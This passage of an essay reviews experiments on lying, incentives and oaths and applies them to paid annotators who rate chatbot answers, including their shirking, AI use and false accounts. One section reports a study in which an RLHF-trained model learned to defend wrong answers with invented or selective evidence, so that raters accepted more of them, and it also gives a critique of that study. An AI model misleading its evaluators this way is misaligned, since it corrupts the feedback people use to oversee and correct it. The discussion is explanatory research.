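The annotator who skips the reading may also differ from someone reporting a coin flip because she could be caught and other people may influence her. Shalvi and colleagues argue that researchers know a lot about people who lie alone and without risk, but much less about people who might be caught or whose lies involve others. The annotator doesn't know how likely the company is to notice, and she may hear from colleagues that everybody does it. Someone who would never lie about a coin flip may come to see leaving long answers unread as a normal part of the job.

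## How much the size of the stakes matters

The evidence is divided on whether people lie more when lying pays more. In die-roll tasks the size of the reward hardly seems to matter, but in some other tasks people lie more when they can earn more. An annotator who clicks without reading gains perhaps a dollar's worth of time. If people lie more for larger rewards, such a small gain should tempt few annotators, and the company should worry mainly about those with more to gain.

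### From a few cents to fifty dollars

In the 90 studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, the most a participant could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50. Each extra dollar of potential gain was associated with a standardized report that was 0.005 lower when they compared different studies and 0.003 higher when they compared groups within the same study. An extra $10 would therefore change the standardized report only slightly, lowering it by 0.05 or raising it by 0.03.

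The estimates are less reassuring for large sums. Over a range of $50, they add up to a fall of 0.25 or a rise of 0.15, both large relative to the average score of 0.234. Very few experiments offered close to $50, so the pooled data are a better guide to small prizes than to large ones.

*On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) extends the finding beyond students. In a die-roll experiment with a broader online sample from the United Kingdom, changing the amount of money at stake did not change how much people lied.

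This is hard to reconcile with the simple formula that Abeler and colleagues fitted to the die-roll data. With the values from the coin example, where half of those who tossed tails lied for £5, the formula predicts that nobody would lie for £3 or less and everybody would lie for more than £9. Real participants don't do this, so the aversion to lying, the fear of suspicion or both must grow with the amount of money at stake.

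### Tasks in which money matters

In Gneezy's deception game, by contrast, more senders lied when their own gain and the receiver's loss both rose from one dollar to ten. To see whether this holds more widely, Gerlach and colleagues estimated the effect of reward size separately for each task, adjusting for the setting and the type of participant. They also looked at 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a higher or lower reward and kept everything else the same.

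| Task | Change in standardized report for each extra dollar a participant could gain | Effect of a larger reward in the randomised studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | +0.01 | More lying |
| Coin flip | +0.005 | None found |
| Die roll | About 0 | None found |
| Matrix task | About 0 | None found |

In the sender-receiver game, an increase of 0.01 means that one more sender in a hundred lies. The coin-flip estimate probably reflects other differences between experiments, because the effect disappeared when researchers assigned the rewards at random.

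Even in the sender-receiver game, Gerlach and colleagues found that the size of the increase in reward did not predict how much more people lied, whether the increase was measured in dollars or as a multiple of the smaller reward. They concluded that something besides the size of the reward influenced how much people lied.

A lie in this game may also change which player ends up richer. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) point out in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* that choices in such games reflect both a dislike of lying and preferences about who gets what. As Hurkens and Kartik argued about Gneezy's results, a sender who lies only for the larger sum may simply want the selfish outcome more.

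### When nobody could ever find out

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, proposed that larger rewards tempt people to lie in die-roll tasks but also make them more afraid of being exposed as liars. A participant who rolls a die in private is unlikely to be caught, but she can't be certain that nobody will find out what she rolled.

Kajackaite and Gneezy first repeated the usual experiment and confirmed that people did not lie more for more money. Then they used a "mind game", where a participant thinks of a result before seeing the real one and afterwards says whether the two matched, so nobody can detect a lie. People lied more in this version, and more still as the reward increased. They concluded that many people weigh the money against how much they dislike lying, and that fear of exposure hides this in the usual experiment.

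The model in Le Maux's paper, slightly simplified, shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that a person would earn *m* for the truth and *n* for a lie, and that the experimenter multiplies every payment by *x*. Lying has a fixed cost *k*, and she also worries about her reputation, which costs her *v* for each euro she claims falsely. Believing that other people lie too makes lying easier for her, by an amount *b*. She lies if

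*x*(*n* − *m*) + *b* > *k* + *vxn*, which means *x*(*n* − *m* − *vn*) > *k* − *b*.

Larger payments make lying more attractive if *v* is below (*n* − *m*)/*n* and less attractive if it is above. Suppose a die pays €1 to €6, *v* is 50 cents, *b* is €5, and *k* is spread evenly across people from €0 to €10. Someone who rolled a 1 could gain €5 by claiming a 6, but would feel worry as bad as losing €3. Adding *b*, she lies if her *k* is below €7, as it is for 70% of people. Someone who rolled a 5 would gain only €1 and feel the same worry, so she lies only if her *k* is below €3, as it is for 30%. Doubling the payments raises the first share to 90% and lowers the second to 10%. The changes among people who rolled a 2 or a 4 also cancel, so half of those who rolled less than 6 lie at either rate of pay. In the mind game *v* is zero, so larger payments always make lying more attractive.

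### A weaker effect with ten coin tosses

Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018), in *High stakes*, also used a mind game but found a much smaller effect. Their 2,015 participants on Mechanical Turk each thought of heads or tails, tossed a coin and reported whether it matched, ten times. Depending on the group, ten matches were worth $0.10, $0.50, $5 or $50. Honest people would report five matches on average, but participants reported 6.28. The average rose by less than 5% between the lowest prize and the highest, which was 500 times as large. The $5 and $50 groups did not differ significantly.

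The $50 prize, however, was worth at most $10 on average. Participants entered a lottery for it only if they reported at least as many matches as another person chosen at random, and one entrant in five won. Asking for ten reports may also have brought back the fear of looking dishonest. Nobody can disprove a single match, but an honest person would get ten out of ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so anyone who claimed it would look like a liar. Kajackaite and Gneezy's participants played only one round, so they had less reason to worry about this.

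Rahwan and colleagues then let participants give part of any winnings to charity. About a third chose to give, and this share didn't depend on the size of the prize. But the givers offered 63% of their winnings in the 10-cent group and 43% in the $50 group. Rahwan and colleagues think that people who had resisted a large temptation felt entitled to keep more. In support of this, they found that givers in the $50 group who felt more moral gave less.

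However, the later drop in generosity may have a simpler explanation that has little to do with honest behaviour when the stakes are high. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people also promised a smaller share of larger lottery prizes to charity, although they had no earlier opportunity to cheat.

### When the experimenter can see every lie

If fear of exposure grows with the reward, large rewards might even make people more honest when someone can check their reports. Le Maux and colleagues found this with 560 participants in Rennes. Each participant opened boxes on a screen and reported the number in the first one. The computer recorded what they had seen, but the experimenters promised anonymity and no punishment for mistakes. Participants played 20 rounds, and some groups learned after each round how many other members had reported honestly.

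| Payment for reporting 1 to 6 | Reports that were lies, no information about others | Reports that were lies, with information about others | Participants who never lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 to €0.60 | 32.5% | 33.6% | 36% |
| €1 to €6 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 31% |
| €4 to €24 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 48% |

Multiplying the payments by ten had no clear effect on lying, but multiplying them by forty reduced it by about a third. Le Maux and colleagues suggest that participants may have worried more about their reputation, disliked telling a bigger lie, felt grateful for the generous payments or felt bad about costing the experimenters so much. They could not tell which explanation was right.

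Their results don't fully support the model above. The model implies that larger payments widen the gap between people who saw a 1 and people who saw a 5, because the first group has more to gain. The gap was about 30 percentage points at the lowest payments and 28 at the highest. Participants seem to have cared more about how far their number was from 6 than about how many euros that distance was worth.

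An average can also hide opposite reactions. Le Maux and colleagues cite work by Hilbig and Thielmann, who found that some people ignore the size of the reward, some lie more as it grows and others lie less. A company that raised annotators' pay might see as much misreporting as before, but from different people.

A new trial may help answer the question for ordinary die-roll tasks. Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo (2026), in *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, planned to recruit 1,250 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Four groups would face a real or imaginary prize of $1 or $10, and a fifth would hear only that they win if they report the winning number. The trial's April 2026 registry entry lists no results. With 250 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect differences of about 12 percentage points but could easily miss smaller ones.

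### Pay for each task

A rater's pay per task is the incentive that most resembles what the experiments varied. Suppose she earns $2 a pair and can compare ten pairs an hour if she reads them properly, or 100 if she just clicks. She earns $20 an hour by working honestly and could earn $200 by shirking. If the company doubles the rate, both amounts double, much as all the payments rose together in Rennes. The die-roll results suggest that this wouldn't change her behaviour much. If the company limits how many pairs she can do, skipping the reading saves her time but earns her no extra money, whatever the rate.

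But if she saves a dollar's worth of time on each of a thousand pairs, she gains $1,000, 20 times the largest prize in the pooled studies. The experiments don't show whether people think about such gains one at a time or all together. Evidence is also mixed on whether people grow bolder with practice. In the Rennes groups that heard nothing about other players, lying rose by 8 to 11 percentage points between the first five rounds and the last five.

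### Losing the account

The annotator could also lose her account with the company and its future earnings. If the account brings in $500 a month and she expects to keep it for another year, it is worth $6,000 to her. Even if each skipped pair had only a one in 1,000 chance of getting her dismissed, it would cost her $6 on average, far more than the dollar of time she saves. An annotator who cared only about money would then read the answers.

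We can't tell from these experiments whether real annotators would respond this way. Gerlach and colleagues left out every experiment in which participants could be punished for lying, and in the studies Abeler pooled, nobody could check the participants' reports. Kajackaite and Gneezy's results suggest that people worry about being exposed even when there is no penalty, but they don't show how much more people would worry if they could lose their income.

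The threat could also make her less honest. If she believes the company dismisses annotators who often disagree with the majority, she may report what she expects others to choose instead of what she thinks.

The experiments also didn't offer sums that matter to a livelihood. The $50 prize was large for Mechanical Turk, where Rahwan and colleagues cite an estimate that workers would accept about $1.40 an hour, which makes $50 about 36 hours' pay. But it was an unexpected bonus, so nobody was relying on it. The study of charitable giving did offer a prize worth about a month's salary, but it measured generosity, not honesty. An annotator who might lose her main income could behave quite differently from someone who might win a bonus.

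### Harm to others

Researchers have varied the harm a lie does, mostly in sender-receiver games. In these games, Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of false messages was about one percentage point lower for each extra dollar the receiver could lose. They found no such effect in the other three tasks they studied.

Larger sums can also make people more honest outside the laboratory. Le Maux and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cohn and others in which people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it held more money. A fuller wallet is more tempting, but its owner loses more if the finder keeps it.

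Both cases involved one victim and a known sum of money, whereas an annotator's careless click may slightly harm a great many people.

### Influence on the model

None of these experiments let participants influence anything like a chatbot. Suppose the annotator would pay $1,000 for a chatbot that took the tenant's side, and her click on A had a one in a million chance of bringing that about. The lie would then be worth a tenth of a cent to her, and even a slight dislike of lying should stop her. But people in die-roll tasks lied about as much for a few cents as for several dollars, so a tiny stake doesn't guarantee honesty. She may also enjoy clicking A however little it achieves, as some people enjoy voting for a candidate who can't win.

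## When a misreport counts as a lie: wording, oaths and excuses

A slight dislike of lying can stop the annotator from clicking A only if she thinks of the click as a lie. She would probably feel she was lying if she had to type "I think A is the better answer" while thinking the opposite, but clicking a button may not feel like saying anything. Several experiments suggest that this difference matters even when the money at stake is the same.

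### A button or a sentence

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, had people play the same game with two sets of labels. They recruited 159 participants at Texas A&M University and put them in groups of two workers and a "staffer". In each round, a computer privately told each worker that she was a beginner or an expert, with equal probability. Both workers then made a report, and the two reports determined their tasks and salaries. A beginner's earnings were as follows:

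| Beginner's report | If the other worker reports "beginner" | If the other worker reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" (true) | $2 | $4 |
| "Expert" (false) | $2 | $4 |

A beginner's report therefore did not affect her own pay. But if she claimed to be an expert, the other worker normally earned $2 more and the staffer $2 less. If two beginners both claimed to be experts, they would get $4 each instead of $2, and the staffer would get $1 instead of $5. Experts always earned more by telling the truth, and at least 97% of their reports were true.

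In the neutral version, workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B" and typed the label. In the explicit version, they typed "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The payoffs were the same in both versions, so people who care only about outcomes, for themselves or others, should behave the same in both.

| Beginners' reports that matched their true type | Neutral labels | Explicit claims |
|---|---|---|
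| Two options | 20.2% | 65.2% |
| Two options, plus a third for declining to answer | 26.5% | 51.1% |

When there were two options, 16 of the 24 workers who saw neutral labels acted as experts in all ten paid rounds, compared with four of the 24 who had to type a claim.

The third option, declining to answer, was meant to make false claims risky, because a beginner who posed as an expert lost $2 if the other worker declined. But so few people declined that the average loss was under ten cents, and the risk had little effect. In the explicit version, beginners declined 8.6% of the time, perhaps because some didn't want to lie or to cost the other worker $2.

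The staffer couldn't have solved the problem just by changing how the workers were paid. The rule was already strategyproof, meaning that nobody could gain by misreporting, whatever the others reported. Following a 1985 result by Rafael Repullo, Brown and colleagues show that any other procedure would have the same weakness if it gave the staffer the outcomes she wanted whatever the workers believed about each other. Under the new procedure, a beginner could act as an expert would and get the same outcome as by falsely claiming to be an expert under the old rule. That outcome is no worse for the beginner than the one from telling the truth.

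The labels turned a choice into a lie, but they may also have made it clearer what was expected. Typing "I am a beginner" reminds a player what the staffer wants to know, which may explain some of the 45-point difference. And because the beginners had nothing to gain for themselves, even a weak dislike of lying could have changed their behaviour. Wording might matter less to someone who would earn more by lying.

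Wording also seems to affect how well oaths work. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, found that an oath halved the number of false messages when the instructions reminded people that "a lie is a lie", but had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral.

### Lies that bad luck could explain

Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, ran an experiment in Lyon with 757 participants, 301 of whom were advisers. In each round, an adviser privately saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star or being blank, and reported a number of stars to an investor. The investor then chose whether to invest his 100 tokens, worth €4. If he did, the computer picked one of the three cards, and he received 300 tokens if it showed a star and 30 if it was blank. The adviser earned 230 tokens if he invested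 and 30 if he didn't, so she had a financial incentive to get him to invest whatever the cards showed.

If she claimed three stars and the computer picked a blank card, the investor knew she had lied. Kingsuwankul and colleagues call this a detectable lie. If she had seen no stars and claimed two, the lie was deniable, because the investor might attribute a blank card to bad luck.

The instructions told advisers to announce the number of stars they saw, but 90.8% of those who took no oath lied at least once in 18 rounds, and 52.3% of their announcements were false. Other advisers had to type an oath, on their honour, to behave honestly and always tell the truth. The investors knew about the oath in the public version but not in the private one. In a third version, the oath was private and advisers collected their pay in cash, so the experimenters couldn't link choices to names.

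| | No oath | Private oath | Private oath, anonymous pay | Public oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who never lied | 9% | 40% | 39% | 74% |
| Detectable lies, as a share of the chances to tell one | 25% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Deniable lies, as a share of the chances to tell one | 57% | 38% | 38% | 14% |

The private oath made many advisers honest even though the investors did not know about it. Hiding advisers' identities from the experimenters made no difference.

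The oath also changed how the remaining liars lied. Among advisers who lied at least once, those who had taken the private oath told a detectable lie at 16% of their opportunities, compared with 28% for those who had taken no oath. The rate of deniable lies stayed at 63%. Avoiding the boldest lies cost the oath-breakers money, because investors in the private version invested after about 90% of three-star claims but only 73% of two-star claims.

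Kingsuwankul and colleagues describe the cost of breaking the oath in two parts:

cost = *α* + *β* × (1 if the lie is detectable, 0 if it is deniable)

Here *α* is the cost of breaking one's word at all, and *β* is an extra cost for a lie that a blank card could expose. If an adviser has sworn privately and sees no stars, and no investor would invest if she said so, claiming two stars earns her about 145 extra tokens on average (73% of 200), and claiming three earns her about 179. She will claim two if *β* is above 34 tokens and *α* is below 145. Kingsuwankul and colleagues think a public oath leaves *β* unchanged but raises *α*, because breaking a promise to someone feels worse than breaking one he doesn't know about.

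In this formula, *β* doesn't depend on how likely the lie is to be exposed. A claim of three stars is certain to be exposed if the adviser saw none, but only a third of the time if she saw two. Advisers who had sworn in private claimed three stars about equally often in both cases (15.5% and 18.5%). The size of the lie doesn't explain their choices either. They claimed two stars 53.7% of the time after seeing none, but three stars only 14.5% of the time after seeing one, although both claims add two stars.

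Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that people under oath answer to an "internal judge" and avoid lies that would leave them with clear proof of having broken their word. They compare such people to a driver who grazes a parked car and leaves without looking at the damage.

The evidence for *β* is weaker than the evidence that oaths reduce lying. About 69 advisers lied without an oath, 44 after a private oath and 20 after a public one, and these groups of liars may have contained different kinds of people. If the oath mostly reformed the boldest liars, detectable lies would become rarer among those who still lied, even if *β* were zero. Kingsuwankul and colleagues reply that this would produce such similar patterns under private and public oaths only by coincidence. But the public group had only 20 liars, so it's hard to be sure how similar the patterns were.

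### Which oaths work

A much larger experiment found smaller effects. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task and then declared their income. A tax of 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by declaring less. The table shows the results for six of the oaths.

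| What the oath said | Average share of true income declared | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| I do this to earn my fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| I swear on my honour to be honest in this study | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| I will be honest in this study (plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Dishonest reporting is a fraudulent way to get money | 88.2% | 22.2% |
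| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| I will be honest when reporting my income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths did significantly better than no oath, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most successful named the act or made clear what counted as dishonest, while appeals to honour and trust achieved little. This fits the idea that people have to recognise a lie before they can be averse to it. But the differences between oaths are less certain than the benefit of taking an oath, because after correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues could not show that any wording was better than the plain oath.

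Half the participants who took an oath ticked a box and half retyped the words. The method made little difference on average, but with the oath that named the act, people who retyped it declared 92.4% of their income, while those who ticked a box declared 86.9%.

The effects may look smaller than in Lyon partly because most of these people were honest without an oath, so there was less lying to prevent. The Lyon advisers also had 18 chances to lie and swore a more solemn oath in a laboratory. Other studies of oaths and commitments to honesty have mixed results. Kingsuwankul and colleagues cite an experiment by Cagala and others in which cheating in an exam doubled when students had to commit to honesty. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced false messages from 56% to 41%, but it worked much better against lies that hurt the receiver than against lies that helped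 both players.

### An oath to tell the truth is not an oath to do the work

In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) tested an oath on 1,366 Mechanical Turk workers. They asked each worker to flip a coin ten times and paid ten cents for each reported head. Half the workers could first choose to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and all but two did.

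Jacquemet and colleagues also timed the workers. They counted anyone who answered within 30 seconds as a shirker, because that is hardly long enough to flip a coin ten times and record the result.

| | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who claimed ten heads | 17.8% | 12.9% |
| Average number of heads claimed | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| Shirkers | 42.6% | 40.0% |

The oath reduced the most blatant lies by about a quarter, but its effect on shirking the coin flips was small and could be due to chance. The workers had sworn to answer truthfully, but the oath didn't mention flipping the coin. Jacquemet and colleagues suggest that workers may also have seen the flips as a slow way to produce a random number, which they could skip without harming anyone. Those who had sworn spent about half a minute longer on the rest of the survey, where their answers might have seemed to matter more.

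After the coin task, workers who hadn't taken the oath were asked to swear that their number was true. They kept their pay whatever they answered, and 69 refused. Of those who refused, 62% had claimed ten heads, and shirkers were also more likely to refuse, so the question helped identify some dishonest workers. But 79 of the 122 workers who had claimed ten heads swore that it was true, though nearly all of the 122 must have been lying.

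### Signing at the top of the form

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people report more honestly if they sign a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards. Its six new experiments, with 5,794 people, found no effect. Many researchers and governments had believed for several years that signing first helped. The idea came from a 2012 paper with two small laboratory experiments and a field experiment on 13,488 car insurance customers. All five researchers who wrote that paper also worked on the 2020 one.

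They also noticed a problem in the insurance data. Customers who would later sign at the bottom had already driven about 15,000 miles more, on average, than those who would sign at the top. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly equal. The research blog Data Colada later published further evidence against the data, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), one of its authors. The failed replications concern only where people sign, so they don't show that signing a declaration is useless.

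### The second roll as an excuse

A person may also misreport without feeling much like a liar if she has a good excuse, which the extra rolls in some die-roll tasks may provide. *Justified ethicality* (2011) found that people who rolled three times tended to report the highest number instead of the first. Someone who rolls a 2 and then a 5 can report the 5 and tell herself that she did roll it. Bassarak et al. (2017) found that people lied just as much when they saw the extra rolls without making them, so seeing a higher number may be enough of an excuse.

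The group results seem to support this explanation. If everybody reported the better of two rolls, only 3% would report a 1, because both rolls would have to be 1, and 31% would report a 6. The shares in between would rise steadily, as they do in many experiments.

However, *Dishonesty and justifications* (Clist and Hong, 2025) shows that other models predict almost the same shares without any such excuse. The better-of-two-rolls prediction also fitted data from a test in which people couldn't have been swapping rolls. Clist and Hong then recorded both rolls and found strong evidence against swapping. Extra rolls may encourage slightly more cheating, but apparently by making people less reluctant to lie in general. These findings also cast doubt on the idea that people in countries with high die-roll scores were mostly reporting the better of two real rolls.

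Other excuses may work better. Kingsuwankul and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and others in which advisers deceived themselves so they could keep seeing themselves as ethical. The advisers found this harder when they had to judge the options before learning which one paid them more.

### A click, a certificate and a reason

Participants in these experiments reported stars, incomes and coin flips, not opinions about a chatbot's answers, so applying the results to annotators is an inference. The annotator comparing two answers about a tenant's deposit might submit three kinds of report, which differ in how clearly they can be false.

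| What she submits | When it is a misreport | What excuse she has | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click on "A is better" | She thinks B is better | "Better" could mean kinder or more supportive | Almost nothing |
| "I read both answers" | She skipped one | She glanced at both | A record of her time |
| "A states the law correctly" | She knows it doesn't | She made a mistake | A lawyer could show that it's wrong, but not that she knew |

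The click is the easiest to excuse. Her pay is the same whichever answer she chooses, as it was for the beginners in Texas, so a more explicit label might be enough to change her mind. The company could ask her to confirm the sentence "I think A would help this tenant more than B". If she thought B was better, she would find that harder than clicking, unless she had persuaded herself that a chatbot should always take the tenant's side.

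If a rater has to certify that she read both answers, she can't skip the reading without lying about a plain fact. The company should mention the reading explicitly, since a general oath to be truthful did little to stop Mechanical Turk workers from shirking. Having her retype the sentence might make it more effective, but if that takes ten seconds, it adds nearly three hours per thousand pairs. She may also come to certify out of habit. And if she has to certify every pair to get paid, she may skip the reading and lie about it. Letting her pass on a few pairs without penalty would allow her to skip those without lying.

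A written reason is harder to produce without reading the answers, but it won't necessarily reveal strategic feedback. If the rater wants A to win, she can write that it is warmer and takes the tenant's problem seriously. That may be true, so she can support a false verdict without writing anything false. The company would learn more by asking for a reason that addresses a specific point, such as the deadline for returning a deposit.

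The company could also make excuses harder to find by hiding information that might bias a rater. A rater who wants a particular firm's model to win may start to see merits in its answers once she knows which are its own. If she learns which model wrote each answer only after scoring it, she will have to change her score to favour that firm, and will find it harder to believe that she is being honest.

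## Paid annotators and evaluators: error, shirking and false claims

An annotator who picks the worse of two answers about a tenant's deposit may have read both and made a mistake, or had no firm opinion and clicked the one that appealed to her at that moment. She could do either without lying or skipping any of the work. If most bad ratings happen this way, lying aversion has little to do with the quality of human feedback, and oaths and honesty tests will barely improve it.

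### Raters who contradict themselves

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one rater had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. That rater had no obvious reason to lie, and none of the three scores is clearly false. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave no basis for a stable preference. In another 14, they judged that the rater could reasonably have seen the answer in two ways. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54.

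Contradictions matter more when a developer uses ratings to decide what is harmful. In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, one person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same help. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

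These figures probably overstate the damage. Close votes can flip whenever some voters drop out, whoever they are. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 can't contradict herself by much, so the scale may have produced part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

Raters who weren't reading would also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. This makes inattention a less likely explanation, but passing a check only shows that someone was reading at that moment. A person who scores the same greeting at 10 and then at 100 may well be hurrying through a task she finds pointless.

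*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence against the hurrying explanation. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details in a new order each time. The 404 people they analysed had passed every attention check, yet they changed their answers between about 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. People who took longer to answer were, if anything, less consistent, the opposite of what we'd expect if haste were the cause.

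An honest rater may also reward features of an answer without knowing it. In a survey beforehand, PRISM participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them, giving factual accuracy an average of 89 out of 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these ratings with the scores that 1,396 of the participants later gave. Features that weren't in the survey, such as an answer's length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as text-based measures of the qualities that were.

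The mismatch was only partial, since people who cared more about a quality did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. But Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. An annotator could therefore be sincere both in saying that accuracy matters most to her and in choosing the longer, more confident answer about the deposit.

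### Raters who believe a bad answer

A model can make such errors more common by producing wrong answers that sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 people through Upwork to judge answers to questions about long texts. Each rater saw the text, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was correct. The raters accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it, while the model's accuracy hardly improved. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. In a similar test with computer programs, the share of wrong programs accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

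Shirking can't be the main explanation. The raters earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had some reason to try. Their overall error rate on the text questions also rose from 43% to 58.5%. Guessing would have made them wrong about half the time, so many of them must have read the arguments and believed them.

Other researchers later examined the code and concluded that it had major bugs. During training, it cut the texts so short that in about 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. It also never gave the reward model the text, so the model being trained could raise its score only by sounding convincing. When the critics reran one of the three set-ups with complete texts, a newer model and other corrections, the model's accuracy rose to about 70% and it no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. Wen's team answered that many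 developers also cut texts short, and that the team had deliberately given the reward model too little information, to imitate judges who have no time to check.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, and the original raters accepted most of the wrong answers, whatever made the model so persuasive.

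Annotators may have even less chance to check than these raters did. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, contractors reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour and worked very fast. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also covers working conditions, including time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. An annotator with too little time makes honest errors that may look like shirking to the company.

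### Work that nobody did

Plenty of paid online work is careless, though. Jacquemet and colleagues counted about two-fifths of Mechanical Turk workers as shirking their coin flips, and that is a minimum, because a worker who took a full minute may have spent it on something else. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people and language models can tell whether "they" means one person or several. The researchers hired 41 crowd workers and had to disregard 23 because of inattention and poor work. They had to pay all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33, while 100 examples from local students cost $68.75.

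Chatbots have made it much easier to hand in plausible work without doing it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid online workers to write free-text responses. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed responses written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use AI to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions.

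A worker who submits a chatbot's text isn't always lying. If the rules forbid AI, or the task plainly asks for her own opinion, submitting the text as hers is a false claim about who did the work. If nobody has mentioned AI, she may think of it as a tool like a spell checker. Nine of the 44 researchers had workers who openly told them they had used AI. Nine of the 155 researchers also used AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use, which didn't forbid it.

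The rules are clearer on commercial projects. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. The projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One anonymous contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is one person's impression, and nobody has published a rate. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, says its contracts strictly prohibit AI use and that it immediately removes contractors once it confirms they have used it.

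This is difficult to confirm. An internal document told reviewers of contractors' work to judge the overall pattern rather than use detection software, because the software is unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, so an honest contractor who writes quickly and blandly could lose her job.

One person Cox interviewed, who had used AI and lost the job, said "I'm not a bad person or worker" and described needing a little boost. Another, who had worked for several AI companies, often chose answers at random, after feeling guilty about it at first. They may not be typical, but both accounts fit the experiments in which people found excuses for themselves or grew bolder with practice.

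### False names and borrowed accounts

Some workers misreport before they rate anything. Jacquemet and colleagues list false claims of eligibility for a task among the documented kinds of dishonesty on Mechanical Turk. Workers can also describe themselves wrongly without lying. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the crowd workers who described themselves as English-language experts did less accurate work than the students, but they may have sincerely overrated themselves.

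People trade false identities to get work on AI projects. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that sell accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more by using a Canadian's or an Italian's account, disguising his location and splitting the wages with the owner. One man said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Sellers also cheat buyers, and one reporter who agreed to buy an account for $70 paid $100 and never received it.

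A worker using a false name may still rate honestly. One told AlgorithmWatch that poor work got accounts suspended, which gave him a reason to be careful. But if the developer wants to know what Canadians think of an answer, even a careful rating from someone posing as a Canadian is mislabelled.

Landymore, citing *Inc.* magazine, reported in Futurism that spammers overran Scale AI's work for Google and collected money for bogus contributions. Scale AI disputes the story. Its spokesperson said in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. If that is true, the spam cost Scale AI money but did not harm Google's models.

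Companies have responded by watching workers more closely. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's freelancers may face identity checks and screen monitoring. A privacy group filed five complaints about this in Europe in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the complaints, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them.

### When skipping pays

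Paying for correct judgements may give raters little reason to read. Under Wen's payment rule, a rater who guessed would have earned $2.25 per question on average. A rater who was wrong 43% of the time earned $2.36, gaining 11 cents for up to three minutes of reading. After the model became more persuasive, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time and earned $2.12, less than they would have earned by guessing.

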